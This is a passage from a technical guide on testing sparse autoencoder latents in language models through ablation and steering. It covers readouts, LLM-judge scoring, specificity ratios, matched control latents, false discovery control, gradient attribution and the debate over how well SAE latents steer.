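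| Rule | Remove A where both fire | Insert A where neither fires |
|---|---|---|
| A and B must both fire | The behaviour stops | Nothing happens |
| Either one is enough | Nothing happens | The behaviour appears |

Removing latent A detects its role when an output requires both A and another latent, B, while inserting A detects it when either latent is enough. For example, the model may need both A, a latent for French, and B, a latent for doors, to write "porte" after "Elle a ouvert la". Inserting A into an English sentence about bread would then not produce "porte", even though the model needs A to write it. Inserting A into an English translation of the French sentence is more likely to work, because B is already active there.

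The two tests also use different inputs, and the effect of an edit can depend on the input. Hoang and colleagues removed many latents, one at a time, in a range of contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. In three types of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, few latents changed the logits in a consistent direction across contexts. The effects varied most for latents involved in copying or rule-following, which makes sense because the word to copy changes from prompt to prompt. A readout based on one fixed pair of words could therefore show such a latent's effect in the removal test but not in the insertion test, or the reverse.

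## Choosing the behaviour, the controls and the pass mark

Ablating a latent that fires on text about France may make the model less likely to write "France". This is weak evidence that the latent carries the concept, because its decoder direction could raise the logit of that one word and do nothing else. A better test measures answers that depend on the concept but use other words, such as the country's capital, its currency or the language on its road signs. If ablation makes all three answers less likely, the model uses the latent's output for more than producing the country's name.

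In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that each respond to a single word, and measured that word's logit after ablation. This readout is fair because the word is the concept. But they had chosen latents whose decoder columns point along the word's embedding (the vector that stands for the word at the model's input), and that alignment alone might explain a drop in the logit. They therefore repeated the comparison against other latents with similarly aligned columns, and the effect remained significant in eight of the nine cases they checked.

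### What each readout misses

The log-probability of an answer is easy to measure and sensitive to small changes, but it can fall without any visible change in behaviour. Cho and colleagues tested SAEs from the public LlamaScope collection on Llama-3.1-8B. In 31 of 32 layers, ablating the single-word latents lowered the words' logits significantly more than ablating control latents did. Yet for about 98% of the latents, the word roughly kept its rank when the researchers converted the ablated layer's activation directly into token scores. A word in 10th place, for example, stayed in the top 20. The two measurements come from different points in the model, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a report that gave only one of them would mislead readers.

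Testing for a concept requires a readout that depends on that concept, not just a general measure of change. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) uses KL divergence, which measures how far all the next-token probabilities have moved. KL divergence rises whichever words become more or less likely, so it can show that a latent affects the output but not that it matters for French.

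Task accuracy is closer to what a user would notice, but it misses any effect too small to change the model's top answer. With the name latents in GPT-2, for example, the right name's lead shrank but rarely disappeared. Researchers also often keep only the examples that the unmodified model gets right. Accuracy then starts at 100% and can only fall, so any disturbance to the model looks like evidence for the latent.

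Both readouts usually cover a single answer. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many studies of model mechanisms look only at the next token, while people use models to write whole passages. Concepts such as politeness or deception may have no single diagnostic word, so the tester has to let the model write a passage and judge that.

### Judging free text

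A language model usually judges the responses. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, has it score the concept, instruction-following and fluency separately. A single combined prompt worked badly, because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. The fluency score guards against fragments of text that relate to the concept but make no sense.

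Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, combine scores for concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), each from 0 to 2, into a harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), with O = 0 if any score is 0

A response that scores 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency gets 1.5 overall. If its fluency score drops to 0, its overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33.

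The judge can also give a high score to a text that only repeats the concept's name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tells its judge that a text may express the concept without the exact label words. That instruction lets a text score well if it describes France without naming it, but a text that only repeats "France" may still score well too. Masking the label words before judging would be a stricter check.

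*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) has human raters score the fluency of a response on its own, then shows them the instruction and finally the concept. They cannot go back, so knowing the concept cannot influence their fluency rating. The study leaves out concepts such as punctuation marks and function words, because successful steering towards them looks the same as broken text.

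Judges are not perfectly consistent either. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a language model scored the fluency of the same 250 texts, generated after a latent had been ablated, three times, and its scores matched 87.6% of the time. Detecting a small difference between two conditions therefore requires many texts or repeated scoring. A judge that gives the same score every time may still be wrong.

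Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, build a control into the score itself. For each prompt, the judge rates three responses without knowing which is which: one from the unmodified model, one steered with the latent, and one steered by the same amount in a random direction. If T is the average rating for the target concept, from 0 to 4, the score is

100 × max(0, (T_latent − max(T_unmodified, T_random)) / 4)

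The score is 50 when the ratings are 2.6 for the latent, 0.2 for the unmodified model and 0.6 for the random direction. The random direction matters because a large push in any direction can change what a model writes about.

Tan and colleagues calibrate the steering strength of newly chosen latents on five separate prompts, and require enough of the steered text to stay coherent. In part of their study, Yang and colleagues choose the strength that scores best on the evaluation prompts, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good. Choosing the latent on the evaluation prompts causes the same problem, so testers should choose both the latent and the strength on prompts left out of the final evaluation.

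### Specificity

Fluent text doesn't rule out other damage. Yang and colleagues measured side effects on language quality, tasks such as mathematics and general knowledge, and safety. Stronger steering generally increased both the presence of the target concept and the side effects, so a tester needs a measure that relates the two.

Bal defines specificity for a removal test as

specificity = fall in the target readout / mean absolute change in the other readouts

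The absolute value prevents changes from cancelling out. If ablation raises one unrelated readout by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3, the plain average of the changes is zero even though both readouts have changed.

A ratio near 1 means the target readout fell about as much as everything else moved. Random noise in the activation could do that, so the result indicates general damage rather than a specific link with French.

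A ratio of zero can mean either that the latent fired without affecting the readout or that it never fired. Bal therefore reports every ratio with the share of concept inputs on which the latent fired. If that share is 100%, a zero is evidence that the model doesn't need the latent for this readout. If the share is 0%, the zero shows only that the latent doesn't detect the concept on these inputs. Intermediate shares matter too, because a fall of 3.0 on one input in ten averages out to 0.3 over all ten.

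The specificity ratio can also be high when the effect is tiny. A fall of 0.002 in the target and an average change of 0.00001 elsewhere give a ratio of 200, and if nothing else changes, the ratio is infinite. So a pass mark should include a minimum fall in the target as well as a minimum ratio.

The tester also chooses which other readouts to include, and easy ones inflate the ratio. For "French", answers to arithmetic questions will probably hardly change, while Spanish and Italian sentences are a harder test. RAVEL, a benchmark that Hoang and colleagues use, includes similarly close comparisons for facts about cities. An intervention should change the country that the model gives for Paris without changing the language or the continent. All the readouts need the same units, since dividing a change in logits by a change in accuracy gives a meaningless number.

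### Control latents

A test of specificity compares the effects of ablating one latent on several readouts. A tester should also ablate other latents, to see whether any of them changes a given readout as much as the target does. A latent drawn at random from the dictionary is a weak control, because it will usually be inactive. The control latents should fire about as often and as strongly as the target.

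Requiring closer matches leaves fewer latents with a usable control. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares one quarter of an SAE's latents with the other three quarters, pairing latents with similar firing-frequency ranks. Before matching, the groups' average frequency ranks differed by 0.715 standard deviations. Allowing a gap of at most 5 percentile points cut this to 0.034 but found partners for only 55% of the latents. Allowing 20 points kept 86% of them and left a difference of 0.165. Two latents that match closely on frequency may still respond to different things, such as grammar and position in the text.

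The edits can also differ in size. Noël found that ablation moved the activation by a median distance of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Adjusting for edit size can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest latents in a trained dictionary with latents from a randomised dictionary that fired about as often. Ablating the trained latents had about 0.68 times as much effect on the output, but 1.69 times as much after dividing by the size of the edit, and both differences were statistically significant. The first ratio compares the total effect of removing a latent, and the second compares the effect per unit of change in the activation.

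Matching the size of the edit from the start avoids having to choose between them. When the target is a set of latents, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds each control by adding random latents until their combined contribution vector is about as long as the target set's.

The tester must also decide at which token to measure the effect. Researchers usually take the token where the latent fires most strongly, which depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that latents with the same number meant roughly the same thing in each. Even so, the strongest-firing token was the same in any two SAEs for only 13.9% of latents. Measuring at different tokens also accounted for about two thirds of the variation in effects. The tester therefore needs to use the same rule to choose tokens for target and control latents, and to measure each latent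 at several tokens.

Several control sets are better than one. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 latents that it had linked to self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B, then three random sets matched for frequency and strength, using the same prompts and random seeds. Ablating the target set sharply reduced self-correction, while ablating the random sets did not reduce it. But with only three controls, a target set no different from them would have the largest effect by chance one time in four, so the evidence depends on how much larger the target set's effect is.

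### A matched-control experiment on Gemma-2-2B

Hoang and colleagues used 20 control sets per test. They worked with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, on the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The model had to do four tasks:

- In sequence copying, a random series of words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- In word content, the prompt ties pairs of trigger words to a label. If "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", the model has to answer "find" whenever both appear among unrelated words.
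- In rule completion, the model applies rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- In translation, it translates a word after seeing some examples.

Each task had 50,000 examples, all of which the unmodified model answered correctly. The researchers selected latents that were active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently active across prompt families. They then set all the selected latents to zero together at that token. They restored the reconstruction error, which they had not done in their analysis of logit changes. Each control set contained the same number of other latents with similar firing frequency and average strength.

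| SAE type | Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy, selected set (%) | Accuracy, matched sets (%, mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sequence copying | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 ± 0.4 |
| ReLU | Word content | 25 | 76.5 | 93.4 ± 4.0 |
| ReLU | Rule completion | 78 | 71.3 | 94.4 ± 1.4 |
| ReLU | Translation | 27 | 89.9 | 98.7 ± 0.5 |
| TopK | Sequence copying | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 ± 1.1 |
| TopK | Word content | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 ± 4.0 |
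| TopK | Rule completion | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 ± 1.8 |
| TopK | Translation | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 ± 0.6 |
| Matryoshka | Sequence copying | 4 | 64.3 | 95.8 ± 2.1 |
| Matryoshka | Word content | 14 | 19.9 | 94.7 ± 1.0 |
| Matryoshka | Rule completion | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 ± 4.6 |
| Matryoshka | Translation | 16 | 66.0 | 97.5 ± 2.4 |

Ablating nine TopK latents reduced word-content accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched sets reduced it to 93.6% on average. In all twelve tests, ablating the selected set did more damage than ablating the matched sets, by at least four standard deviations of the matched-set results. This is strong evidence that the selected latents contribute more to the tasks than their activity alone would predict.

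The smallest drop, 4.3 points for copying with the ReLU SAE, shows why the controls matter. Compared with the unmodified model, even this drop had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if ablation had no real effect. But ablating the matched sets, whose latents were chosen at random, also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. Over 50,000 examples, that would be 850 new errors and a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵⁶. The 2.6-point difference between the two drops is more useful than either p-value.

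Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that ablating a set of latents does not show that each one is necessary. One of the nine word-content latents may account for nearly all of the 81.6 points lost, or each may account for about nine points. The latents may also be redundant, so that the others compensate when one is removed. To distinguish these cases, a tester would have to ablate each latent alone, then ablate the other eight with that one left in place.

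The controls also do not show whether the latents serve only this task. The overlap the researchers report for the TopK SAE implies that four of its five copying latents are among the nine for word content, so ablating those nine would probably harm copying too. A specificity measure would count that harm as damage to another task, but a comparison with control latents on word content alone would not detect it.

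### Testing many latents

If a tester examines 10,000 latents that have no effect and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 500 will pass by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that interventions do not remove this problem, and proposes a way to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of passing results that are false.

A common method for this is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

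p_k ≤ (k/m) × q

where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. The k results with the smallest p-values then pass. Cho and colleagues applied the procedure to 208 tests with q = 0.05, and 178 passed. On average, up to 5% of such passes would be false, or about nine of the 178.

Each of these tests compared all the single-word latents in one layer with their matched controls, so a pass does not mean every latent in that layer has an effect. In a separate check of 2,872 such latents from LlamaScope, ablation lowered the word's logit for 88.3% of them and changed it by more than 0.1, in either direction, for 69.7%. Correcting for many tests reduces the number of passes that occur by chance, but the tester still has to decide how large an effect must be to count.

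### Where to set the pass mark

Two hypothetical latents, A and B, are both matched to French. The target readout is the log-probability of the correct French word, and ten other readouts measure changes elsewhere.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the target readout | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean absolute change elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Specificity | 6.0 | 1.07 |

Suppose the tester requires a fall of at least 0.20 and a specificity of at least 3. Latent A passes and latent B fails, although ablating either one does the same damage to French. Other thresholds give other verdicts:

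| Minimum fall | Minimum specificity | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.20 | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.20 | 10 | Fail | Fail |
| 0.35 | 3 | Fail | Fail |

If matched random latents lowered the target readout by only 0.04, both A and B would show clearly larger effects than the controls. For B, this would show that the model relies on the latent, but not that it does so for French.

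The averages could also hide a problem with latent A. Nine of its other readouts might change by 0.01 and the tenth, for Spanish, by 0.41. The mean would still be 0.05 and the specificity 6, but A would affect Spanish more than French, making it a better candidate for "Romance language" than for "French". The tester can catch this by reporting the largest change among the other readouts as well as the mean. Averages over prompts can also hide differences. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, describes a latent that seemed important for a name-prediction task but took part in only one of the task's two word orders.

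No single threshold would suit every study. In Bal's small artificial model, where only one feature was active at a time, the median specificity of matched latents in a well-trained SAE was about 134. In GPT-2 small it was 1.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34, and only seven latents matched their concepts well enough to count. A minimum of 3 would fail at least four of those seven, while a minimum low enough to pass most of them would be trivial to meet in the artificial model. The two settings used different readouts and matching rules, so the gap between the medians doesn't measure how much worse the GPT-2 latents are.

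The appropriate minimum effect varies just as much within one model. Cho and colleagues found that, in one family of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, ablating a single-word latent lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. A threshold of 0.1 would suit the late layers but exclude most of the early ones, even though ablations in the early layers disrupted the layers after them more. Hoang and colleagues call the thresholds in their classification of latents "reporting gates rather than universal constants".

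The tester can still justify a pass mark for a particular study. The minimum fall in the behaviour should be large enough to matter for the intended use and larger than nearly all the falls from matched controls. The minimum specificity should reflect how much damage to other behaviours is acceptable for that use. The tester should fix both before seeing the results, and publish the underlying falls, changes in other behaviours and firing rates so that readers can apply a different pass mark.

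## Choosing which latents to test

To ablate each of the 16,384 latents in a small SAE separately on 200 prompts, a tester would have to run the model about 3.3 million times. Testers therefore rank the latents by something cheaper and intervene only on those near the top. They can rank by activation, by output effect or by gradient:

| Ranking | What the tester computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | How closely the latent's firing follows the concept or the model's answer | Ordinary runs of the model, with no intervention |
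| Output effect | How the output changes when the tester amplifies the latent on one or a few prompts | One extra run per latent and prompt |
| Gradient | How fast the readout would change at the start of the planned edit | One forward and one backward pass per prompt, for all latents together |

A backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to a small change in each internal number.

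The choice matters because a latent whose firing predicts the model's answer may have little effect on that answer. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents with FDFI, a statistical method that measures how much each latent's activations help to predict the answer's log-probability. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit vector a quarter as long. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

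Both ablations made "Turkish" more likely. In a removal test, the readout has to fall, so testers should rank latents by the signed effect, not just its size.

### Estimating an effect from the gradient

Let H be the activations at the SAE's layer for every token but the first, F(H) the readout and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention adds. Guo and colleagues define the intervention's attribution as

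α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) is the rate at which the readout changes with each entry of H. Its product with the edit estimates the change in the readout, assuming that rate stays constant throughout the edit, and E averages this over prompts. For zero-ablation, the edit at each token is −z d. If z is 2 at some token and the readout rises at a rate of 0.3 per unit along d, that token contributes −0.6.

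This is the approximation −z J d from the first section, applied to a single readout. Once the tester has the gradient for a prompt, each further latent requires only a dot product, so this method can cover a whole dictionary.

### Why observed activations leave the effect open

Suppose an activation H has two entries that are equal on every prompt, so H = (X, X). The first might come from a latent for French and the second from a latent for accented letters, if the two always fire equally in the tester's sample. Suppose also that later layers use only the second entry, so the readout is F = x₂.

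In the data, the readout goes up by 1 whenever x₁ does, so a probe that reads x₁ predicts that raising x₁ by 1 will raise the readout by 1. But the intervention changes only x₁. The activation becomes (X + 1, X), the readout is still X, and the effect is 0.

More prompts of the same kind would not help. The readouts x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 have identical values on every prompt in the sample, yet raising x₁ by 1 changes them by 1, 0 and 0.5. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this, which goes as follows:

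1. Subtract the observed activations from one another. The differences span all the directions in which the sample varies, and n prompts give at most n − 1 of them.
2. Choose a direction v at right angles to all of these. Every activation in the sample has the same component along v.
3. Add the term t v·(x − a) to the readout, where a is one of the observed activations and t is any number. The term is zero on every prompt in the sample, so every F1 score, correlation and probe coefficient stays the same.
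4. If the average edit has a component along v, the new term changes the average effect. By choosing t, we can give the edit any effect we like, positive or negative.

Observed activations therefore don't determine the size or sign of the effect when the average edit is not within the span of the observed variation. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, and in the median case more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the span. That figure is partly due to the small groups, because a larger sample would cover more directions.

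The proof also allows for readout functions that trained networks may never compute. But a tester with the model's weights does not need to guess which function the model computes, because a backward pass gives its gradient directly.

### What separates the probe's prediction from the attribution

A probe's coefficient becomes a prediction when the tester multiplies it by the average change that the edit makes to whatever the probe reads. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, ρ, and show that its gap from α always splits into three terms:

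ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

They give a small example of each, in which the other two terms are zero:

| Term | Where it comes from | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The readout curves between prompts | H is −1 or 1, F = x³, the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | Something the edit leaves alone varies along with what the probe reads | H = (X, X), F = x₂, the edit adds 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
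| Edit-gradient covariance | The edit is larger on prompts where the readout is more sensitive | H is 0 or 2, F = x²/4, the edit sets H to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the x³ example, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. The covariance term is always zero for steering, which adds the same vector to every prompt. It can be large for ablation, because ablating a latent that rarely fires makes a large edit on a few prompts and none on the rest.

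The ablation example also shows a weakness of α. Ablation lowers the readout from 1 to 0 when H is 2 and changes nothing when H is 0, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe happens to be right, but the gradient estimate is twice the true size because the curve flattens on the way down to zero. The gradient estimate can also be too small. If a later layer responds the same way to any z above 1, a latent at 3 has a gradient of zero, although removing it might stop the behaviour.

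Integrated gradients, which Guo and colleagues mention as a refinement, can correct this. The tester averages the gradient at several points between the current value and zero. In the x²/4 example, the average slope between 2 and 0 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the right answer, −1. Each extra point requires another backward pass per prompt, and every latent needs its own path, so this suits a shortlist better than a whole dictionary.

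### How well gradients predicted real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested one SAE in each of four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word, completing the "Mary and John" sentences and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. The readout was the log-probability of the right answer, and the probe measured the activation's component along the latent's direction at the last token.

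For latents that FDFI had selected, the attribution of a steering edit was much smaller than the probe's coefficient. The median ratio of their sizes was between 2.8% and 4.6%, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficient could produce a small ratio even if the two quantities were equal. The researchers simulated that case, and the median ratio was between 6.7% and 22.6%. For every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the real one.

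To see whether the attributions or the probe coefficients were right, they steered along the 380 directions with the largest probe coefficients. The attribution was closer to the measured effect in all 380 cases, and the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. However, the steps changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent in the median case, and a correct gradient will almost always predict the effect of such small steps accurately.

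Ablation is a harder test because the size of the change depends on the latent rather than the tester. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a disagreement. It used only the last token, so it predicted zero for every latent that was inactive there.

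They also fitted probes to averages over all the tokens, which almost eliminated these zeros. These probes still overstated the attribution several times over, and on average had the opposite sign for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average. Reading only the last token therefore caused only part of the problem.

The gradient was less reliable about size than about sign. Its correlation with the measured ablation effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models. For steering, it also fails at high strengths, as the section on interventions described, and this affects the ranking. In 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers checked whether the latent with the largest attribution also had the largest steering response per unit of edit:

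| Size of the steering edit | Combinations where the top latent was the same |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 28 of 28 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 of 28 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 of 28 |
| Expected from a random choice | 3.3 of 28 |

A gradient ranking is useful for choosing latents to remove or to insert at values they normally take. It is little better than chance for choosing latents to clamp at five or ten times their maximum activation, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

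Finally, Guo and colleagues used each of several rules to select up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. The sets with the highest attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. Ranking latents carefully by activation may therefore work nearly as well as using the gradient, though simple correlations do much worse.

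All of these comparisons measured how much the answer's log-probability moved, and none measured specificity.

### Latents that detect and latents that write

A tester without a specific readout in mind can amplify a latent and see which words become more likely. Arad and colleagues use this method to separate input latents, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output latents, which mainly influence the next word.

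Arad and colleagues base both of their scores on the tokens that a latent's decoder column promotes. They find these tokens with the logit lens, a standard tool that applies the model's final conversion from activations to token scores directly to the column, skipping the layers in between. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

The input score, which can be computed without intervention, is the share of the latent's strongest-firing tokens that are also among these 20. A latent that fires on "primary" and whose column promotes "primary" scores high.

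For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They then take the best-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without. Because V is very large, r/V is close to zero for any token near the top of the list, and the score is then roughly the rise in that token's probability.

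They scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Very few had high values on both scores, and most had a value near zero on at least one. The pattern also depended on depth:

| Part of the model | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| First half | High | Near zero |
| From the middle to about two thirds | Low | Low |
| Last third | Near zero | High |

A latent from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It fired on "primary", and its column promoted the same word. When the researchers steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promoted "hair", and when the researchers steered with it at moderate strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

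The "primary" latent did affect the output, in a way consistent with passing information about the word just read to later layers. A tester who measured only the effect on the word "primary" would have missed this. The output score has the same limitation because it favors latents that directly promote particular words. It could be low for a latent that represents France in the middle of the model and influences answers about capitals and currencies through later layers. Arad and colleagues suggest that latents in the middle layers have some intermediate role, and those may be the ones an auditor most wants to test.

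The score also comes from a single prompt. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect of steering varied between prompts and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. A latent that has no effect on the output after "In my experience," may still affect it in a conversation about medicine.

### The dispute over SAE steering

*AxBench* started an argument about whether SAE latents are any use for steering. It compared them with several other methods on Gemma-2-9B, and they came near the bottom. Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used badly chosen latents. They repeated the SAE part with the same pairs of concepts and latents, then removed the pairs whose latents had low output scores. Scores run from 0 to 2:

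| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (learning a steering direction from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

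The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly the gap between the last row and the scores *AxBench* had published. But the repeat without a filter already scored higher than the published results, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Filtering multiplied the repeat's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

Filtering also removes the harder concepts instead of providing better latents for them, so the last row averages over fewer concepts than the rows above it. The filter may reject the only latent for a concept that someone needs to steer towards.

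Arad and colleagues also found that a strict filter raised the number of on-topic words per text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This is weaker evidence, because the on-topic words were the same 20 tokens that determine the output score. *AxBench* uses a separate judge, so its scores are a better check.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the benefit of the filter on SAEs they had trained for three models. Filtering latents by output score raised the average steering score by 70% to 80%. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average rose from 0.133 to 0.233.

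In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that poor labels were much of the problem. *AxBench* had taken its concepts from labels that a language model wrote. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post with its topics. They matched latents to tags using a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per site.

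Jørgensen and Hansen's steering scores came close to the LoRA result in *AxBench* on several sites. That would put SAE latents above the difference between average activations, a simple baseline, but below prompting. The scores are not directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen used their own concepts and a separate strength for each latent. Their method also steered Llama-3.1-8B poorly.

Leaving out the output score made their results only slightly worse. When they kept the original labels and changed only the latents, the ones their method selected steered better than random ones, even without the output score. This is evidence for ranking latents by activation, at least when people have labelled the texts and the concept is a broad topic such as baseball.

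The judge also makes errors. When a latent labelled "spain" was clamped, the model answered a request for a code example with a comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. When a latent for "alcohol" was clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave that answer the top score for both concept and instruction.

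These scores measure control over a model, not whether a latent carries a concept. Prompting scores highest on *AxBench* because developers train models to follow instructions, which is unrelated to what any latent does. A latent with a score of 0.5 could still clearly outperform its matched controls in an insertion test.

### Whether readable latents steer better

If latents with accurate labels also steered well, a tester could start with the best-labelled ones. Wang and colleagues looked for a link between interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how accurately the labels predicted when latents fired, and they measured steering with *AxBench*.

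The Kendall rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's correlation compares SAEs two at a time, so a value of 0.30 means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was near zero or slightly negative among the least sparse.

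Each data point in this analysis is a whole SAE, not a single latent. The result helps someone choose between two dictionaries, but it does not show that a well-labelled latent steers better than a badly labelled one in the same dictionary. A relationship across dictionaries may not hold within one, just as richer countries may have longer life expectancy even if income makes little difference within each country.

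Wang and colleagues also proposed a ranking of their own, which measures how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Using the latents with the largest changes, they got higher steering scores than with the output score:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
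| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper gives an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. That figure appears to be the difference between two percentages, each calculated relative to the scores without selection. Dividing the third row by the second gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The method also tries several groups of latents and keeps the one that steers best, which probably inflates its scores somewhat.

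After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. A measure of confidence involves no concept, so the method finds latents that strongly influence the output in any direction. The judge then checks whether the influence fits the label. Such a ranking favors latents that affect the output most at a given strength. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids this by comparing steering methods at strengths that shift the output probabilities equally.

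Some latents may steer more easily than others partly because of their neighbours in the dictionary. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the decoder weights alone can predict how easily a latent steers. In its example, a latent with many similar decoder columns pushed the model past a threshold for refusal at a much lower strength than an isolated latent did. Steering along such a latent's direction also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions, so some of the effect may come from those neighbours. A tester who favours latents that steer easily should therefore include close neighbours among the controls.

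Neighbours can also explain why a ranking by activation misses useful latents. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with sets of 100 or more latents chosen by how differently they fired on two kinds of text. They then made 32 new sets by replacing the lower half of a top-100 set with latents picked at random from those ranked between 50th and 150th. Some of the new sets steered better than the original. We would expect this by chance if the ranking were uninformative in this range, so the result mainly shows that the difference between 60th and 140th place means little.

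Several low-ranked latents also pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, which can leave one part of a concept near the top of the list and another far down. They added each top latent's closest neighbours to the set, giving less weight to less similar ones. Most success rates rose by only one or two percentage points, although one rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

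### Drawing up the shortlist

How to rank latents depends on what the tester wants to learn. A tester who wants to know how often matched latents pass an interventional test has to select them by the match alone. If the tester first discards those with small effects, most of the rest will pass, and the pass rate will reflect the filter instead of the matching rule.

The gradient is the better starting point for finding whichever latents the model uses for a concept, provided that the readout depends on the concept. The tester can also take gradients for the comparison readouts to get a rough estimate of specificity for every latent in the dictionary. With one target, ten comparisons and 200 prompts, this takes 2,200 backward passes. Latents that raise or lower all the readouts together then rank lower, before anyone spends time testing them.

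It makes sense to add the latents with the highest F1 for the concept to this list, since the gradient can miss a latent when the readout is flat around that latent's current value. The tester should also check that each latent fires on the test prompts, and use different prompts for the ranking than for the final ablations.

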